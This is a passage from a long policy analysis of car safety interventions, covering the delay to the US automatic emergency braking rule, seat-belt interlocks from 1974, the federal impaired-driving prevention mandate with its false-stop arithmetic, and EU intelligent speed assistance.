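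The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) then filed a petition against the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, postponed the amendments that NHTSA had made in response to earlier petitions, and their new effective date was 20 March 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's summary from April, described carmakers as still uncertain when the rule would take effect and in what form.

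On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031 and the one for small manufacturers to 1 September 2032. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes a notice of proposed rulemaking with 60 days for public comment, although the headline suggests a final decision. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA issues a final rule. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, correctly calls the delay proposed, and IIHS says NHTSA is seeking an extension. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) treats the delay as already decided.

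NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the reason was that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to NHTSA, model year 2025 cars still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The announcement gives no figures for those tests, so they are hard to compare with the rapid progress NHTSA cited two years earlier.

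Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. It argued that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also found the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy self-driving cars faster, since those cars also rely on automatic braking.

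The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers could meet the standard, because it includes systems that do far less than the standard requires. Delay could still be harmful. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could result in up to about 720 more deaths, though fewer if carmakers upgrade their systems before they have to.

### Manual override and switching off

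The requirements of FMVSS 127 contain no rule on whether a driver may cancel the braking with the accelerator or the steering wheel, whereas the UN regulation guarantees that option. The FMVSS 127 tests with a stopped or slower vehicle do not show what happens if a driver accelerates or swerves, because the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning and keeps the car straight.

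The standard is much stricter about switching the system off. Under the eCFR text, carmakers may not provide a control that stops AEB from meeting the requirements. There are exceptions for vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies, for low-range four-wheel drive and towing modes, and for other vehicle functions that interfere with AEB. The system must normally come back on each time the driver starts the car. A driver may therefore be able to override a single braking event but not choose whether the system will be active on the next trip.

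The Alliance and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow an off switch because AEB might brake unnecessarily on racetracks, in parades, in cars supporting cyclists in a race, or when a kayak on the roof hangs over the windscreen. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system should detect equipment such as a kayak and deactivate itself, and that the exceptions already covered some of the other cases.

Volkswagen also submitted data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers can switch AEB off. Over more than 12 million trips, drivers switched it off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars (about 60), and they switched it off on fewer than 0.005% of trips (at most about 600). NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States.

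The Volkswagen data are good evidence that drivers can have an off switch without many of them leaving the system off. They are weaker evidence about what would happen under FMVSS 127, since a system tuned to avoid all contact at higher speeds might brake more often when drivers think it should not. The data also suggest that few drivers needed the switch. If so, NHTSA's ban would inconvenience few people, though they might have good reasons for wanting to turn the system off.

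### False braking

When a car brakes hard for no reason, the main danger is that the vehicle behind will run into it. FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, which a radar can mistake for an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking (enough to slow it by about 9 km/h every second), but slightly weaker false braking is allowed.

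NHTSA acknowledges that two tests cannot cover every situation and relies on investigations and recalls for the rest. It says it has investigated false braking several times and that carmakers have recalled vehicles because of it. The Drive, which published Perez's article, has also reported complaints from hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners that their cars braked for no reason. Complaints can't show how often false alarms happen, because many drivers never report them, and in 2024 NHTSA did not have enough data to estimate the rate.

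Because crashes are rare, even a system that seldom brakes falsely could make more false interventions than justified ones. Americans drive roughly 5 trillion kilometres a year, so the 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019 were about one for every 2.3 million kilometres. A system that braked falsely once every 230,000 kilometres, perhaps once in a car's lifetime, would brake falsely about ten times for every rear-end crash. It would still be worth having if a false intervention did less than a tenth as much harm as a missed one. That is plausible on an empty road but less so in dense, fast traffic.

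Carmakers argued that the ban on contact would make false braking more common. Toyota reasoned that higher test speeds force the car to brake earlier, when it cannot yet predict what the driver ahead will do. A simple calculation supports part of this argument. To avoid a stationary obstacle by braking alone at 8 m/s², a car must start braking at least 0.9 seconds before impact at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds before impact at 100 km/h (speed divided by twice the deceleration). If a driver can instead avoid the obstacle by moving two metres sideways, and the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 5 m/s², steering takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 100 km/h, the car must therefore start braking while an attentive driver still has time to steer round the obstacle.

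Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or change direction before the car reaches them. The Alliance was concerned about a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars. It calculated that the car would have only 0.35 seconds to respond, and that a human driver following behind could not react that fast. For a narrow car, under the least favorable set-up the test allowed, the time fell to 0.15 seconds. NHTSA agreed that the test was stricter than it had intended and required more space between the car and the parked vehicles.

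NHTSA dismissed most of the other warnings about false braking as largely speculative, because the petitioners had not shown that false braking would become more frequent. The agency itself assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars, which was also a guess. It accepted that the estimated benefits would be smaller without this assumption, but since it put them at 17 to 21 times the costs, false braking would have to do a great deal of damage before the costs exceeded the benefits.

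Toyota and Volkswagen proposed a compromise that would allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that allowing such contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious injuries and one more death a year. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 80 km/h, allowing an impact at 10 km/h would shorten the braking distance by only half a metre, giving the system about 0.02 seconds more to decide whether to brake. The compromise would mainly help cars that narrowly fail the test.

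Designers have better ways to reduce false braking than waiting until the last moment. They can combine sensors so that one checks the other, and keep updating the estimate of a pedestrian's path as the car gets closer. Better sensing can reduce both false and missed interventions, whereas a later or less sensitive trigger reduces false interventions but increases missed ones. Designers can also restrict the conditions in which the system works. FMVSS 127 does not require AEB at or below 10 km/h, partly because systems have trouble in tight spaces such as crowded car parks, and partly because a driver has more time to brake at that speed.

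In its November 2026 proposal, NHTSA asked carmakers and the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Two years earlier, it had found the carmakers' evidence of these risks insufficient.

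## Cars that refuse to start: seat belts in 1974 and impaired drivers now

Automatic emergency braking takes control of a moving car for a few seconds. An *interlock* acts earlier, keeping a parked car from starting or moving off until the driver meets some condition. Nobody has to react within a second, and a car that stays parked won't hit anything. But a driver who cannot meet the condition, or whom the interlock blocks by mistake, may be unable to leave.

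The United States has twice moved to require this kind of lockout for ordinary drivers. In 1973 NHTSA began requiring one for seat belts, and Congress banned the requirement 14 months later. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology that stops drunk or otherwise impaired people from driving. The agency has not yet proposed a rule, partly because existing technology would stop too many sober drivers.

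### Seat, belt, engine

In the early 1970s American cars had seat belts, but only 12 to 15% of people wore them and no law required it, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study that Congress requested. NHTSA preferred airbags, or belts that fastened automatically, but carmakers were slow to introduce them. From January 1972 the agency accepted a buzzer and a flashing light instead. They came on for at least a minute if the car was in gear and the driver or front passenger had not buckled up.

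Drivers soon found ways to silence the buzzer permanently by making the sensor register a belt in use. Some left the belt buckled and tucked it behind the seat, while others tied a knot in it so it could not retract.

NHTSA required the interlock from 15 August 1973, for cars of model year 1974. It checked the order of events as well as the position of the belt:

1. A sensor in the seat registers that someone has sat down.
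2. That person pulls out the belt or fastens it.
3. The starter works.

The engine would not start if the driver's belt had been buckled or knotted before the driver sat down. The same check applied to the front passenger. If someone undid a belt during the trip, a warning sounded, but the engine kept running.

Drivers could get past the interlock without fastening the buckle by pulling the belt out more than four inches (10 cm). Yet they had to belt up even to let the engine idle or roll the car a few metres up the drive.

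### More belts, then fewer

Interlocks clearly changed behaviour at first. Leon Robertson, whose 1975 study the Transportation Research Board summarises, recorded whether drivers were wearing belts at 138 sites in and around six American cities:

| Car | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| Model year 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| Model year 1972, buzzer and light | 25% |
| Model year 1973, buzzer and light | 28% |
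| Model year 1974, interlock | 59% |

The share wearing both lap and shoulder belts rose even more, from 7% in 1973 cars to 48% in 1974 cars. Buyers of new 1974 cars may have differed from other drivers, but that is unlikely to explain a jump of 31 percentage points, because belt use had barely changed between the 1972 and 1973 models. NHTSA's own survey of 19 cities found a similar jump, from about 28% to about 67%.

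The gain then shrank as many owners disconnected the interlock or bypassed it. NHTSA had hoped that people who had to buckle up every day would form a habit, but the owners who defeated the system never formed one.

A trial that NHTSA funded before the requirement took effect had pointed to this problem. It compared buzzers and interlocks in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with neither device, 49% and 51% in cars with two versions of the buzzer, and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and those with the more demanding systems were more likely to say so.

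The buzzer worked almost as well as the interlock in rental cars but did almost nothing in people's own cars. The Transportation Research Board attributes part of this difference to tampering, since people are less likely to disable a device in a car they will soon return. An owner could silence the buzzer permanently by tying a knot in the belt. The interlock's large advantage in private cars therefore came partly from drivers having learned to defeat the buzzer but not yet the interlock.

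This matters for any lockout in a machine that its user owns. Hard protection held in the steering experiments because the drivers could not rewire the simulator, but a car owner has months to find the right wire to disconnect, or can pay a mechanic to do it.

### Congress bans the requirement

On 27 October 1974 a new law prohibited NHTSA from requiring either interlocks or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. Motorists had complained to their representatives about the interlock, which NHTSA had introduced without adequate field trials. Many found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, and the sensors that detected occupants were unreliable. If a sensor mistook a heavy bag for a passenger, the car would not start until someone moved the bag or buckled it in.

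After Congress rejected the interlock, which people hated, NHTSA replaced it with a light and a buzzer that lasted four to eight seconds and that people could ignore. NHTSA then tested several kinds of reminder on 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport. Of the drivers with the eight-second version, 13.1% wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

Belt use eventually rose, from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in 2002, mainly because states made belts compulsory and enforced the laws with wide publicity. Drivers could still set off without a belt, but they were fined if the police caught them. Belt use took nearly two decades to reach the level the interlock had achieved in its first year, but the gain lasted.

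### Gentler pressure

The 1974 law never stopped carmakers from fitting interlocks voluntarily, though they were wary of doing so. For the Transportation Research Board's study, NHTSA interviewed 106 people who did not always wear a belt and held discussion groups with 35 who did. It presented four systems, in rising order of force:

- Ford's BeltMinder, which chimed and flashed on and off for up to five minutes
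- a prototype from Saab, whose chime grew more intense as the car went faster
- an entertainment interlock, which kept the radio off until the driver buckled up
- a transmission interlock, which let the engine run but kept the car out of gear

Among people who wore belts only some of the time, nearly two-thirds called the stronger reminders acceptable and about 80% thought they would work. In general, the more intrusive a system was, the less acceptable people found it. These opinions came from a small group of people who had recently bought a car or meant to, and what people say about a device can differ from what they do with it. But early research on the BeltMinder in actual use found a statistically significant 7% increase in belt use.

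The gentler interlocks disable less of the car than the 1974 version, which kept the engine from starting. An unbelted driver can still get to a hospital if the interlock only silences the radio. An interlock that keeps the car out of gear prevents that trip, but the driver can at least run the heater while looking for the buckle.

How forceful a seat belt system needs to be depends on why people do not wear their belts. About a fifth of drivers in NHTSA's survey wore theirs most or some of the time, and they often said that they had forgotten or were only going a short way. A reminder is enough for people who forget, because they do not object to wearing a belt. About 4% rarely or never wore a belt, and many of them objected to belts on principle. Only an interlock is likely to get this group to wear belts, but they also have the strongest motive to disable it. They have the most to gain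 from it, since people who do not wear belts crash more often.

Even the strictest seat belt interlock is fairly easy to live with, because people who always buckle up hardly notice it, and anyone it stops, rightly or wrongly, can usually satisfy it within seconds. A lockout for drunk drivers is harder to live with, because it must test every driver on every trip, and a sober driver it wrongly stops has no comparable way to satisfy it.

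### What the 2021 law requires

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, told NHTSA to issue a safety standard for "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from February, quotes the definition. The technology must do at least one of two things:

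- monitor the driver's performance to identify accurately whether the driver may be impaired
- detect accurately whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, which is 0.08 grams per decilitre

In either case the system must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean that the people in the car don't have to do anything directly. When it detects a problem, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The word "limit" seems to allow a milder response than a full lockout, such as a cap on speed.

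The final rule was due by 15 November 2024, but the law allows up to three more years if a standard could not yet meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules. So far NHTSA has only asked for information, in a January 2024 notice that drew more than 3,000 distinct comments. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the mandate, noted in October 2026 that the agency had still not formally proposed anything.

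Carmakers will have two to three years to comply once NHTSA issues a final rule, according to the *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law. Even a rule issued at the end of 2026 would not bind carmakers before the end of 2028. If NHTSA had met its original deadline, the requirement would have begun between late 2026 and late 2027, which is probably why so many people expect it in 2027.

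Carmakers may also have reasons to act before a rule exists. IIHS has announced that by 2030 it will take account of features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, when it gives its top safety award, and NHTSA is considering something similar for its new-car ratings. A carmaker that installs such a feature to win an award can choose one that customers will tolerate.

### The votes in Congress

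Opponents have tried several times to stop the rule by cutting off its funding. In November 2023, the House of Representatives rejected an amendment from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, by 229 votes to 201 (The Federalist, 2023). Massie tried again on 22 January 2026 and lost by 268 votes to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK, 57 Republicans voted against the amendment in 2026, up from 19 in 2023.

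In May the House transport committee voted 37 to 27 against removing a proposed industry roundtable on impaired-driving technology from a bill, according to an amendment tracker from AMPO (2026), an association of regional planning bodies. But on 3 June the House Appropriations Committee, which handles spending, voted 33 to 26 for an amendment that would block section 24220 while preserving money for research, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026). MADD (2026) objected that the amendment would replace a duty to write a safety standard with permission to study the technology.

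That committee vote did not repeal the mandate, and the spending bill would have to pass both chambers before it could bind NHTSA. In July Scott Perry, who had also tried to remove the roundtable, was promoting a separate bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, to repeal the mandate outright (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*).

### No remote switch

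The name of Perry's bill reflects a widespread belief that the law lets the government turn off people's cars. After the January vote, Representative Keith Self wrote that House members had ensured "the government can shut off your car whenever it wants". By July the rumour had spread so widely on social media that Consumer Reports published *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* to correct it. Hughes (2026) also wrote that the government would not turn off cars remotely, in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*.

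The belief is wrong because Section 24220 describes equipment that detects impairment and responds to it inside the vehicle, and gives no official a way to stop a particular car. MADD adds that the law does not authorise tracking, the collection of driving data, or access by the police or anyone else. MADD is not a neutral source, but the definition that NHTSA quotes supports it on remote control.

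Privacy remains a reasonable concern. A law that does not authorise data collection may still allow it, and a car that measures alcohol on every trip produces readings that insurers, employers or prosecutors might want. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before it can propose a rule.

The slogan also draws attention away from a stronger objection, which is that the driver would have nobody to appeal to unless the designers provided someone. The car would make the decision itself, following rules that NHTSA and the manufacturer had written years before, and no official would know about the case. Andy Harris, who chairs the conservative House Freedom Caucus, instead complained to Breitbart News about "the federal government controlling your car" (*Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*).

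### Detecting alcohol without asking

NHTSA and a carmakers' coalition have worked on alcohol sensors since 2008. One type measures alcohol in the driver's breath, and another shines light into the skin and analyses the reflected light. Several states are trying the breath sensor in government vehicles, but this version requires the driver to breathe toward it. No production car can passively measure whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration has reached 0.08%.

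The alternative is to infer impairment from behaviour. Cameras can track the driver's eyes and face, and the car can measure how much it weaves in its lane. Most camera systems now on sale are built to detect drowsiness or inattention, not alcohol. The car can't measure weaving until it is moving, so weaving can't be a basis for refusing to start.

Alcohol sensors misclassify drivers most often near the legal limit, where NHTSA calls the error rate unacceptably high. Suppose a sensor's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.005. A driver at 0.075 would then get a reading above the 0.08 limit about 16% of the time, and the sensor would miss a driver at 0.085 just as often. It would almost never stop someone at 0.06. Raising the cut-off to 0.09 would nearly eliminate false stops for the driver at 0.075, but the sensor would then miss the driver at 0.085 about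 84% of the time.

Most such errors would affect people who had been drinking, though not enough to break the law. A passive breath sensor has to separate the driver's breath from everyone else's, so it can make a worse mistake by attributing a passenger's alcohol to a sober driver. The hardest case may be a sober person driving several drunk friends home, which safety campaigns encourage.

NHTSA also needs a test that produces consistent results across carmakers. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, and it is exploring one for touch sensors. Testing a camera system would require different tools, because it relies on how a person looks and behaves. NHTSA cannot measure how breath or touch sensors perform in production cars until those cars have them.

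### The base rate

Very few trips involve a drunk driver, so even an accurate detector would mostly test sober drivers. NHTSA cites a survey estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. If each episode is one trip, about 1 trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver.

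Suppose the detector is right 99.9% of the time for both groups. It then stops 99.9% of the 127 million impaired trips, which is almost all of them. It also wrongly stops 0.1% of the other 226.9 billion trips, or about 227 million. The share of stops that are correct is:

127 million ÷ (127 million + 227 million) ≈ 36%

Nearly two out of three people whom the car refused to carry would be fit to drive. A person who makes 1,000 trips a year would meet a false refusal about once a year. The result changes quickly with accuracy:

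| Accuracy for both groups | Sober trips stopped | Impaired trips missed | Stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 1.3 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 12,700 | 85% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 1,270 | 98% |

NHTSA warns that 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false stops and missed impaired drivers. That range is lower than the agency's trip figures imply, and NHTSA does not explain how it arrived at it. Based on those trip figures, accuracy would have to be 99.99 to 99.999% for errors to fall within that range. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to even 99.9%.

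These inputs are rough. The trip estimate is for 2022, while the drunk-driving estimate is for 2020, when the pandemic disrupted travel. They also come from different sources with different methods, and an "episode" may not be exactly one trip. If people under-report drunk driving and the true number is twice as high, the share of stops that are correct at 99.9% accuracy rises to 53%, but the number of sober trips stopped hardly changes.

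Errors may also be concentrated among certain drivers. If a medical condition affects a driver's eye movements, a camera might misjudge that person every morning, while most people never have a problem. Requiring a second test to confirm impairment would cut false stops from 227 million to about 227,000 and still catch 99.8% of impaired trips, provided the two tests fail independently. But the second test would not prevent a false stop if whatever caused the first error was still present five minutes later.

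### Is 36% too low?

A lockout that is wrong most of the time may still be defensible, depending on how much harm each error does. Crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, which is about 30% of all US traffic deaths and roughly one death for every 10,000 impaired trips.

The cost comparison for steering interventions also applies to lockouts. If 36% of the drivers stopped are impaired, a lockout does more good than harm as long as stopping a sober driver does less than 56% as much harm as letting an impaired one go. NHTSA values the deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion for 2023, or $1,300 for each of 127 million impaired trips. The lockout would therefore do more harm than good only if the average false stop cost more than about $730. Most would probably cost much less, such as a taxi fare or a late arrival at work.

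This estimate favours the lockout because it assumes that no drunk driver disables the system, borrows an older car or gets a sober person to start the engine. That is hard to believe given the history of the belt interlock, especially as people who often drive drunk would have the most reason to look for a bypass. But the $165 billion covers only deaths, and preventing injuries would add to the benefit.

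According to MADD, IIHS has estimated that technology to prevent impaired driving would save more than 10,100 lives a year, equivalent to 81% of drunk-driving deaths in 2023. A system would have to be accurate and hard to defeat to save nearly that many, and the full benefit would come only after cars equipped with it had replaced most older ones.

Averages also hide who is harmed and who benefits. The car would sometimes refuse to start for people who have done nothing wrong, while those it saves would never know. Most voters would be wrongly refused within a year or two, so they would easily recognize the harm. In 1974, a much smaller nuisance was enough to end the seat-belt interlock, even though it had doubled belt use.

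### Before departure and on the road

NHTSA thinks preventing or limiting movement probably works well if the car detects alcohol before it sets off. The choice is harder once the car is moving, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash, and so could letting the driver continue. The agency is still studying what a car should do then, and one of its projects concerns only a dashboard warning light.

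A system should need stronger evidence to stop a moving car than to keep a parked one from leaving, because acting unasked calls for more certainty than refusing. But some of the best evidence, such as steering and lane position, is available only once the car is on the road. Blood alcohol can also keep rising after the last drink, so someone who leaves a bar immediately may pass a lockout test at the kerb and exceed the limit ten minutes later. A car that detects impairment on a motorway might warn the driver first and then help them reach a safe place to stop. This takes longer than stopping at once but avoids leaving a stationary car in fast traffic.

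### Emergencies

Opponents often raise the case of a sober driver who must leave at once, perhaps to escape a wildfire or a violent partner, and whose car will not start. This is the worst kind of false intervention, because preventing the car from starting, usually the cautious option, leaves the driver in danger.

Such cases would probably be far rarer than deaths from drunk driving, though not negligible. Suppose one trip in 10,000 is so urgent that a delay puts someone in danger. Of the 227 million false stops a year at 99.9% accuracy, about 22,700 would then fall on urgent trips. More than half of those would have to end in a death to match the 12,429 people killed by drunk driving in 2023.

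That calculation assumes that the detector works as well in an emergency as on an ordinary morning, but a camera system might not. Someone who is terrified, injured or crying may look and move like an impaired driver, so false stops could be concentrated on the trips where they do the most harm. Even when the driver really is over the limit, they may be in danger, and driving two kilometres at low speed may be safer than staying.

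An emergency override would help both of them, but a drunk driver who just wanted to go home could also use it. When soft protection resists the steering, a driver's insistence is informative because it reflects the driver's judgment. Alcohol impairs that judgment, so this is one of the weaker cases for letting the driver have the last word.

A designer could still make the override less attractive to people who don't need it. The car might allow a short trip at low speed with its hazard lights flashing, or connect the driver to a person who can authorise the start. But low speed is little use when fleeing a fire, and a call needs a phone signal. Requiring a call would also bring back an outside party with power over the car, which is what opponents of the "kill switch" fear.

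### Breath tests for convicted drivers

Courts already order some drivers to use an alcohol interlock, a breath tester that keeps the engine from starting if it measures too much alcohol. NHTSA calls these devices "proven effective" at keeping people convicted of drunk driving from doing it again, and supports state laws that require them.

MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) counts the engine starts these devices have blocked. More than 336,000 of them were in 2025 (Walford, *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*, 2026). The count shows that the devices often block starts, but it doesn't measure how many crashes they prevented, because one person may try several times in an evening and some may then take another car.

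A lockout is easier to justify for convicted drivers largely because they are more likely to be impaired when they start the car. Suppose that one in 50 of their starts would be impaired, compared with about one in 1,800 for all drivers. With the same 99.9% accuracy, 95% of refusals would be correct instead of 36%. The measurement is also easier because the driver blows directly into the device, which does not have to pick out one person's breath in a shared cabin.

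The refusal also has a different authority behind it, a court that has heard a case against this particular driver. The driver knows about the device and the reason for it. Tampering can have legal consequences, whereas the owner of a 1974 car could cut a wire without facing any. But a court-ordered interlock cannot stop a drunk driver whom no court has yet convicted. Section 24220 would cover those drivers as well.

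## Speed assistance that drivers can override or switch off

Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 has had *intelligent speed assistance* (ISA). ISA works out the local speed limit, shows it on the dashboard, and warns the driver or slows the car if it exceeds the limit. Any driver can override ISA or turn it off. Some US states have begun requiring people with a record of dangerous speeding to use a version without an off switch.

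### From road sign to accelerator

The car finds the speed limit from an electronic map, a camera that reads signs, or both. The camera may read a sign meant for the slip road, and the map may not include recent roadworks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the car to recognise a numerical sign within two seconds of passing it. Where a national limit depends on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, the car may assume the most common case.

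Carmakers can choose how the car responds to speeding:

| Form | When it starts | If the driver keeps speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound stops within 5 seconds |
| Flashing light, then a pedal that vibrates or pushes back | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | Pedal stops within 12 seconds |
| Pedal resistance alone | Within 1.5 seconds | Stops within 20 seconds |
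| Automatic speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | Continues until the driver overrides it |

The sound or vibration comes sooner the further the car is over the limit. A driver who holds 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone hears a sound after four seconds, for at most five seconds. The sound stops within about 150 metres and normally doesn't return until the driver slows to below the limit, releases the accelerator and presses it again, or reaches a lower limit. The Commission capped the warnings to reduce annoyance, which also makes them easier for a determined speeder to tolerate.

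Automatic speed control cuts engine power, and in cars it may also brake gently. It is a soft protection, since the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Carmakers are not allowed to make flooring the pedal the only way to override it, but drivers can choose that stricter setting. Someone who knows that they speed when they are late can use it to make speeding harder in advance.

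### Off for one trip

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers must also be able to switch ISA off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

This default-on rule is probably meant to stop a moment's irritation from disabling the system for good. A driver may switch ISA off because it misread a sign at roadworks, then forget to turn it back on. If the setting lasted, that one press would remove the protection for years. Under the rule, switching ISA off lasts for only one trip, so a person who makes 1,000 trips a year has to press the button 1,000 times to avoid it entirely. People who feel strongly will do so, but those who are indifferent will probably leave it on.

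Unlike emergency braking and lane-keeping, ISA need not take a sequence of actions to switch off, so a carmaker can provide a single button.

The driver keeps authority over the car's speed, and the owner's manual must explain that the driver is still responsible for obeying the actual limit, even if the dashboard shows a different one. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) must not keep or transmit records of a particular driver's speeding beyond what it needs to function or what other vehicle rules require.

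### A quiet limiter and a loud warning

In *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Interface Study* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, summarises an experiment it commissioned from the University of Leeds. Oliver Carsten's team had 30 people drive a 14.3 km route in a simulator, once without assistance and once with each of five versions of ISA:

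- bursts of a high-pitched beep
- an accelerator that pushed back harder the further the car was over the limit
- an accelerator that vibrated
- automatic speed control, which the driver could override by pushing through it
- the same speed control with a vibrating accelerator

Drivers rated automatic speed control without vibration the most pleasant, followed by the pedal that pushed back. They found the beep and the vibrating pedal stressful and the most annoying. On a scale from −50 (annoying) to +50 (pleasant), speed control scored 3.5 when drivers rated it as if they were alone, and the beep scored −15.5.

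When they imagined having a passenger in the front seat, the gap widened to 13.3 against −24.4. ETSC's explanation is that a passenger can hear the car's speeding warning but probably won't notice the speed control.

These ratings are evidence that people don't always prefer the milder intervention. A beep is milder than speed control in that it leaves the car's speed entirely to the driver, but it is noisy and embarrassing, and the driver still has to slow down. Speed control takes a little authority from drivers but doesn't require them to do anything. The ratings fit Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture that drivers accept a machine that does what they failed to do, at least for drivers who sped unintentionally.

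The experiment provides weaker evidence about people who speed on purpose. The drivers mostly kept to the limit even without assistance, perhaps because researchers were watching, and none of the versions significantly changed how well they complied. The systems also apparently had the correct limit throughout, so no driver had to override a car that had misread a sign. Drivers could always override the speed control, so its good rating doesn't extend to a limiter without an override.

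### Opinions from people who have not tried it

American surveys suggest the opposite. In *ISA in the USA?*, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) assigned 1,802 US drivers to consider one of three forms of speed assistance and asked whether they would find it acceptable and keep it turned on. More than 60% of those assigned a warning agreed, compared with about half of those assigned a resisting accelerator or a speed limiter. Adjusting for differences between the groups removed most of the preference for warnings. After that adjustment, drivers were 21% more likely to say they would keep the resisting accelerator on than the limiter.

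Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025) surveyed 286 California drivers in *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*. The drivers preferred systems that advise or support them over ones that fully control the car's speed. Many worried about losing autonomy, as well as about reliability and privacy.

The surveys and the Leeds experiment may measure different things. Someone who reads about a limiter is likely to think about losing control, whereas someone who has just driven with both a limiter and a beeper knows how each feels. The countries also differ, and the Leeds sample was small. The surveys are probably the better guide to whether people will buy or vote for a system, but experience should count for more in predicting whether they will leave it on.

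Only a quarter to a third of the American drivers accepted an intervention at 1 to 2 mph over the limit, but majorities accepted one at 10 mph over. The EU rules put ISA near the strict end of that range, because the car must respond to small excesses. But a 10 mph threshold lets a car reach 40 mph on a 30 mph street, and at that speed it has 78% more kinetic energy than at 30 mph.

The draft IIHS *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) for American cars covers what the system is set to when the driver starts the car, how it displays the speed limit and how it warns the driver.

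### When the car misreads the limit

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses cars for insurers, published road tests of ISA in June 2026. Its testers spent more than three weeks driving three cars a total of about 4,500 miles (7,200 km). Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

| Car | Correct limit, by distance | Correct limit, at changes of limit |
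|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

Auto Express's headline claim that the technology fails "25% of the time" is too harsh. The MG showed the wrong limit after about one in four speed limit changes, but over less than 9% of the distance.

Thatcham criticises the EU approval test over that gap. To pass, a car must show the right limit over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. A long motorway stretch at one limit can make up for many errors in villages, where the limit changes often and matters most to people on foot. Thatcham wants approval tests to count changes of limit as well. Yousif Al-Ani, its chief engineer for driver assistance, suggests a pass mark of at least 90%, which only the BMW would have reached among these three cars.

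The criticism is persuasive, although the approval process also includes separate tests of whether the car recognises signs. Three cars on British roads are too few to show how common such errors are across Europe. But on a commute with ten changes of limit, the MG would get between two and three wrong on average, and the BMW about one. The errors are likely to recur in the same places, so a driver might get the same false warning every morning.

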